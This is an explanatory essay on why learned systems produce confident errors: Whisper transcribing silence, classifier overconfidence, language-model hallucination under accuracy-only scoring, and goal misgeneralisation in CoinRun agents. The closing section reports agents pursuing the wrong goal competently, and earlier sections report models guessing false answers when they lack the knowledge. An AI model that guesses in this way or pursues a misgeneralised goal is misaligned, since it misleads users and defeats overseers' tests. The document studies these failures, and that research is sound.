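Whisper invents text far more often when a recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues found a rate of 86.88% for the same version on another test set, in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The rate evidently depends heavily on which sounds the researchers choose, so neither figure predicts how often Whisper invents text in ordinary use.

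Silence and music usually contain enough information to show that nobody is speaking. Aparin and colleagues found that they could use Whisper's internal values to identify audio that led to invented text. By adjusting these values during transcription, they cut the rate of invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% with no loss of accuracy.

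Some of the invented phrases probably came from the training data. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) cites work linking "Thank you for watching" in Whisper's transcripts to YouTube content. If videos in the training data had that caption over closing music, Whisper learned the error from those videos, much as weather models may have learned from ERA5 to predict winds that are too weak.

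Distribution shift also matters, but how much is hard to isolate. Atwany and colleagues tested 20 speech models on recordings that included court hearings, medical conversations and air traffic control. They used a language model to identify invented text, and report that its labels agreed closely with people's. The hallucination rate correlated with a measure of distribution shift at 0.91. That measure used LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, as its reference point rather than each model's own training data. Recordings unlike audiobooks may also be noisier, in which case some words are missing from the sound.

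The standard score can hide these errors. Word error rate is

(S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words actually spoken. An invented ten-word sentence in a 1,000-word interview raises the rate by one percentage point, as much as ten small mistakes would. In a silent recording N is zero, so the rate is undefined. A high rate does not always mean invention either. In an example from Atwany and colleagues, a model heard "hungry action hippos fruit" as "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", which has an error rate of 75% but stays close to the sound. Another turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you."

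Speech recognition systems newer than Whisper also write text when nobody speaks. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) compared several on recordings that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%, while the paper's own model did so for 4.5%. The model's developers put the test set together themselves, so the ranking may not hold on other recordings.

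Their model is designed for whispered speech, where the recording may not contain enough information to determine what was said. If noise completely covers a faint word, no software can recover it from that recording, although the surrounding words may allow a good guess. A second microphone closer to the speaker might pick up the word.

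## What carries over to classifiers, language models and agents

The evidence is mixed for the general rule these cases suggest, that learned models give confident, plausible and wrong answers outside their training data. Some classifiers become less confident as their input becomes less like their training data, and language models often invent answers to ordinary questions.

### How confident classifiers are far from their training data

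An image classifier computes a score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If there are two classes and their scores differ by g, the higher-scoring class gets the probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A gap of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network this gap grows without limit. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. Multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually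 enters one region and stays there, where the score for class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

The gap between two classes' scores then grows in proportion to α, and the confidence approaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have the same v in the same region, a mild condition for a normally trained network. If all the scores are divided by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, the confidence still approaches 100%, but at larger α. Classifiers whose scores depend on the distance to known examples instead give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data.

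Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite tendency for inputs of ordinary size. As inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs moved towards a constant, usually close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 10% for each class. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers.

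Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, the bias. After training, the matrices respond mainly to the few directions that familiar images use. An unfamiliar image has more of its signal in other directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases mostly determine the output. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant answer.

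The two results are compatible. In a two-class ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies the gap by α. Suppose a familiar image gives a gap of 5, for 99.3% confidence. If the network passes on only a tenth as much signal from an equally bright but unfamiliar image, the gap is 0.5 and the confidence is 62%. Making that image 20 times brighter would raise the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. The drift towards caution is therefore more relevant to photographs and scans with a fixed brightness range, while the theorem is more relevant to sensor readings or laboratory values with no upper limit.

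Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Images of digits that they had altered to fool a classifier produced stronger internal signals than ordinary digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimates age from faces drifted towards its constant when the pictures were blurred, but not when they contained scattered noise. With noise, it predicted higher ages, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore trigger a strong response if it contains something the network has learned to detect. The reported trends are also averages over datasets, which can hide confident errors on individual images.

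The constant that a network's output drifts towards on unfamiliar inputs is a safe answer under some losses but not others. In one experiment, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network trained to predict rewards drifts towards abstaining. This network abstained more often on unfamiliar images, while a standard classifier almost never abstained. A network trained with squared error drifts towards the average of its training targets, and its output doesn't indicate any uncertainty. If the task is to estimate age from a face, the average age is plausible for any face, so the drift itself can produce a plausible error.

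### When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy elsewhere

Models that do better on familiar data often also do better on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on both kinds of data. They converted the accuracies to a scale based on the normal distribution and plotted one against the other. On many datasets, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. For example, if a shift lowers every model's accuracy by half a standard deviation on that scale, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data drops to 78% on unfamiliar data, and one with 95% drops to 87%.

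For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a new collection built in the same way. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. The fit was much looser for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where the line explained 88.1% of the variation for models first trained on other images and 53.6% for models that were not.

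The pattern did not hold for tissue samples from a new hospital. Models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on samples from the new one. Much of the difference between hospitals came from staining and imaging, and moving a reconstruction network between hospitals involves the same kind of change. Learned MRI methods also often keep their ranking under a shift, but Jalal and colleagues' tests on abdominal scans showed that they do not always.

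In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy training data combined with irrelevant input features can make the line slope downward, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on unfamiliar data. For a linear classifier, they also proved when these conditions lead to a large error after a shift.

### Adversarial examples and the jump between labels

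An invisible change to a photograph can make a classifier label a cat as a fire truck. This closely resembles the perturbations that ruin MRI reconstructions, but Antun and colleagues call the two problems "totally unrelated". They argue that a classifier has to make a decision, so the answer must jump from yes to no somewhere between a picture with a cat and one without. This makes the function that the network approximates discontinuous. Reconstruction from frequency data, they argue, allows accurate methods whose output changes smoothly with the input.

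A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, but this forces instability only near the boundary between labels, and a clear photograph of a cat should be far from that boundary. Suppose that every real picture of a cat is at least a distance of 2 from every real picture of a fire truck, and that a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest real picture. Its output still jumps at the boundary, but no change smaller than 1 can make it label a real picture of a cat as a fire truck.

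Smoothness doesn't guarantee stability in reconstruction. As the two-coil scan showed, even a continuous method may have to change its output sharply for tiny differences in the data. A stable and accurate classifier ought to exist for clear photographs, since people can see the cat in both versions, but an undersampled scan may not allow a reconstruction method that is both stable and accurate. Instability may therefore be easier to avoid in classification.

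### Facts that appear once in the training text

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to be helpful and accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their main example is birthdays. No pattern connects a person with a date, so a model can learn a birthday only by seeing it in training. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate text, and text about birthdays usually gives a date rather than saying it is unknown. The model therefore tends to give a date even for someone whose birthday it has never seen. If all 365 dates are equally likely, it is wrong 364 times in 365.

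The general theorem compares writing a statement with judging one. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The model can act as a judge if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Test this judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and call its error rate err_judge. The share of errors in the model's own output is then at least

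err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements the judge accepts and the total probability of those statements in real text. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

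For one unseen birthday, V contains one date and E contains 364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct one, and is wrong on half of the test. The judge accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the model's true error rate of 364/365.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, roughly 20% of the birthdays in further text will be new to the model. The exact bound subtracts δ and some correction terms, which reduce 20% to about 18% with 100 million training examples. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

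*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything the source of the training documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because it works with any chosen set of errors.

### How close this comes to a null space

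The birthday argument resembles the one about undersampled scans. In both, several possible truths fit the same evidence, so any answer the system gives will be wrong for some of them.

| | Undersampled scan | Unseen birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilities that fit the evidence | Brain with or without a small cyst | 365 dates |
| Where the information is missing | This patient's measurements | The training text |
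| Compromise answer | An average image, perhaps unlike any patient | "I don't know" |
| What would settle it | More k-space lines | More text, or a search |
| Who is subject to the limit | Every reconstruction method | Models calibrated to their training text |

The last row shows the most important difference. When two brains produce identical measurements, no rule can tell them apart, but a language model can avoid false statements altogether. Kalai and colleagues describe an easily built model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Such a model is badly calibrated to ordinary text, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For the same reason, OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

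A trigram model, an older kind of language model, is a closer match to the null space. It predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of" to predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" follows. It makes the same prediction for both sentences, so its error rate across them is at least one half, however much text it was trained on. The model's own input lacks the information needed to tell the two apart, as in a scan that skips a frequency. A longer window could supply that information, as extra measurements could for the scan.

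Language models also make false statements when they have the information they need. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters harder. They also give false references, even though published works are usually mentioned many times in training data. These errors are closer to that of an MRI network that discards a lesion the scanner recorded.

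*Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats distribution shift as a separate cause of error. A model may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier because such questions are rare in its training text. But models also get birthdays wrong, even though questions about them are common, just as an MRI network can miss a cyst in a patient from the population it trained on.

### Scores that reward guessing

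Language models can say that they don't know, but they still guess after further training. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

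If a wrong answer loses L points and the model is right with probability p, the expected score of answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of the work, tests the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. It adds a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

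| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at a penalty of 3, worse than if they had never answered, even though the question included the penalty.

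Agreement between two answers from a language model is a more useful check than agreement between two MRI reconstructions. A language model that guesses a person's birthday at random will seldom give the same date twice, whereas two sampled reconstructions of the same brain scan will usually both leave out a rare lesion. The check would still miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

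*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded on this benchmark when it came out in April 2026, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was nearly 90%. It failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers made up a little under 40% of the total. A model can therefore have the highest accuracy and still usually give a wrong answer when it should decline to answer.

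Models with equal knowledge can differ greatly in how often they abstain instead of giving a false description. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the subjects. Llama abstained on about 31% and gave false descriptions for 30%, while Gemma abstained on under 3% and gave false descriptions for 59%. However, abstaining can leave many questions unanswered. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of them.

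*PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. Among its six main models, the share of invented answers ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. On average, the models accepted the false premise 33.4% of the time when a question asked what the thing meant, but 16.2% of the time when it asked whether the thing existed. So in many cases a model could recognise the invented term but still defined it when asked what it meant. Models that abstained more on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones.

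A search can supply a missing fact, much as an extra k-space line supplies a missing frequency. But some facts are not published anywhere, and if a search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

### An agent that runs past the coin

An agent can have all the information it needs and still do the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train agents on tasks including the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

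The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Under their formal definition, the agent must get a low reward and behave in a way that is more likely from an agent pursuing some goal than from one pursuing none. An agent that gets stuck against a wall doesn't meet this definition. The researchers argue that competently pursuing a wrong goal may be the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can do more damage than a helpless one.

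This error comes from an ambiguity in training rather than from a null space, since the coin is visible on the screen. On every training level, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so the training data could not separate the two goals, just as the measured frequencies could not separate the two striped images. Training produced an agent with the goal that was apparently easier to learn. As with a plausible reconstruction, the usual test would not have revealed the problem, because an agent with the wrong goal scores well on levels like those in training.

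More training data can correct the agent for all later levels, whereas an undersampled MRI scan needs new measurements from each patient. A single level with the coin in the middle is enough to distinguish the goals, because reaching the coin earns 10 points and running past it earns none. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect them anywhere.

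A little variety in the training data may not be enough to stop a model from relying on the wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position slightly during training, the agent still headed for the corner in tests. It stopped relying on location only when the cheese was placed within a quite large region during training.

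Sometimes the training data don't determine which answer is right. The researchers trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards were consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape, so whether the choice was a mistake depends on which one the designers cared about.

All these agents were small networks in simple games, so the results show that the failure can happen, but not how often larger systems, such as agents built on language models, pursue a wrong goal. Later work on the same game suggests that an agent may not always need new rewards to correct itself. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued to learn, without reward information, on levels with the coin elsewhere. It reportedly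 went for the coin there.
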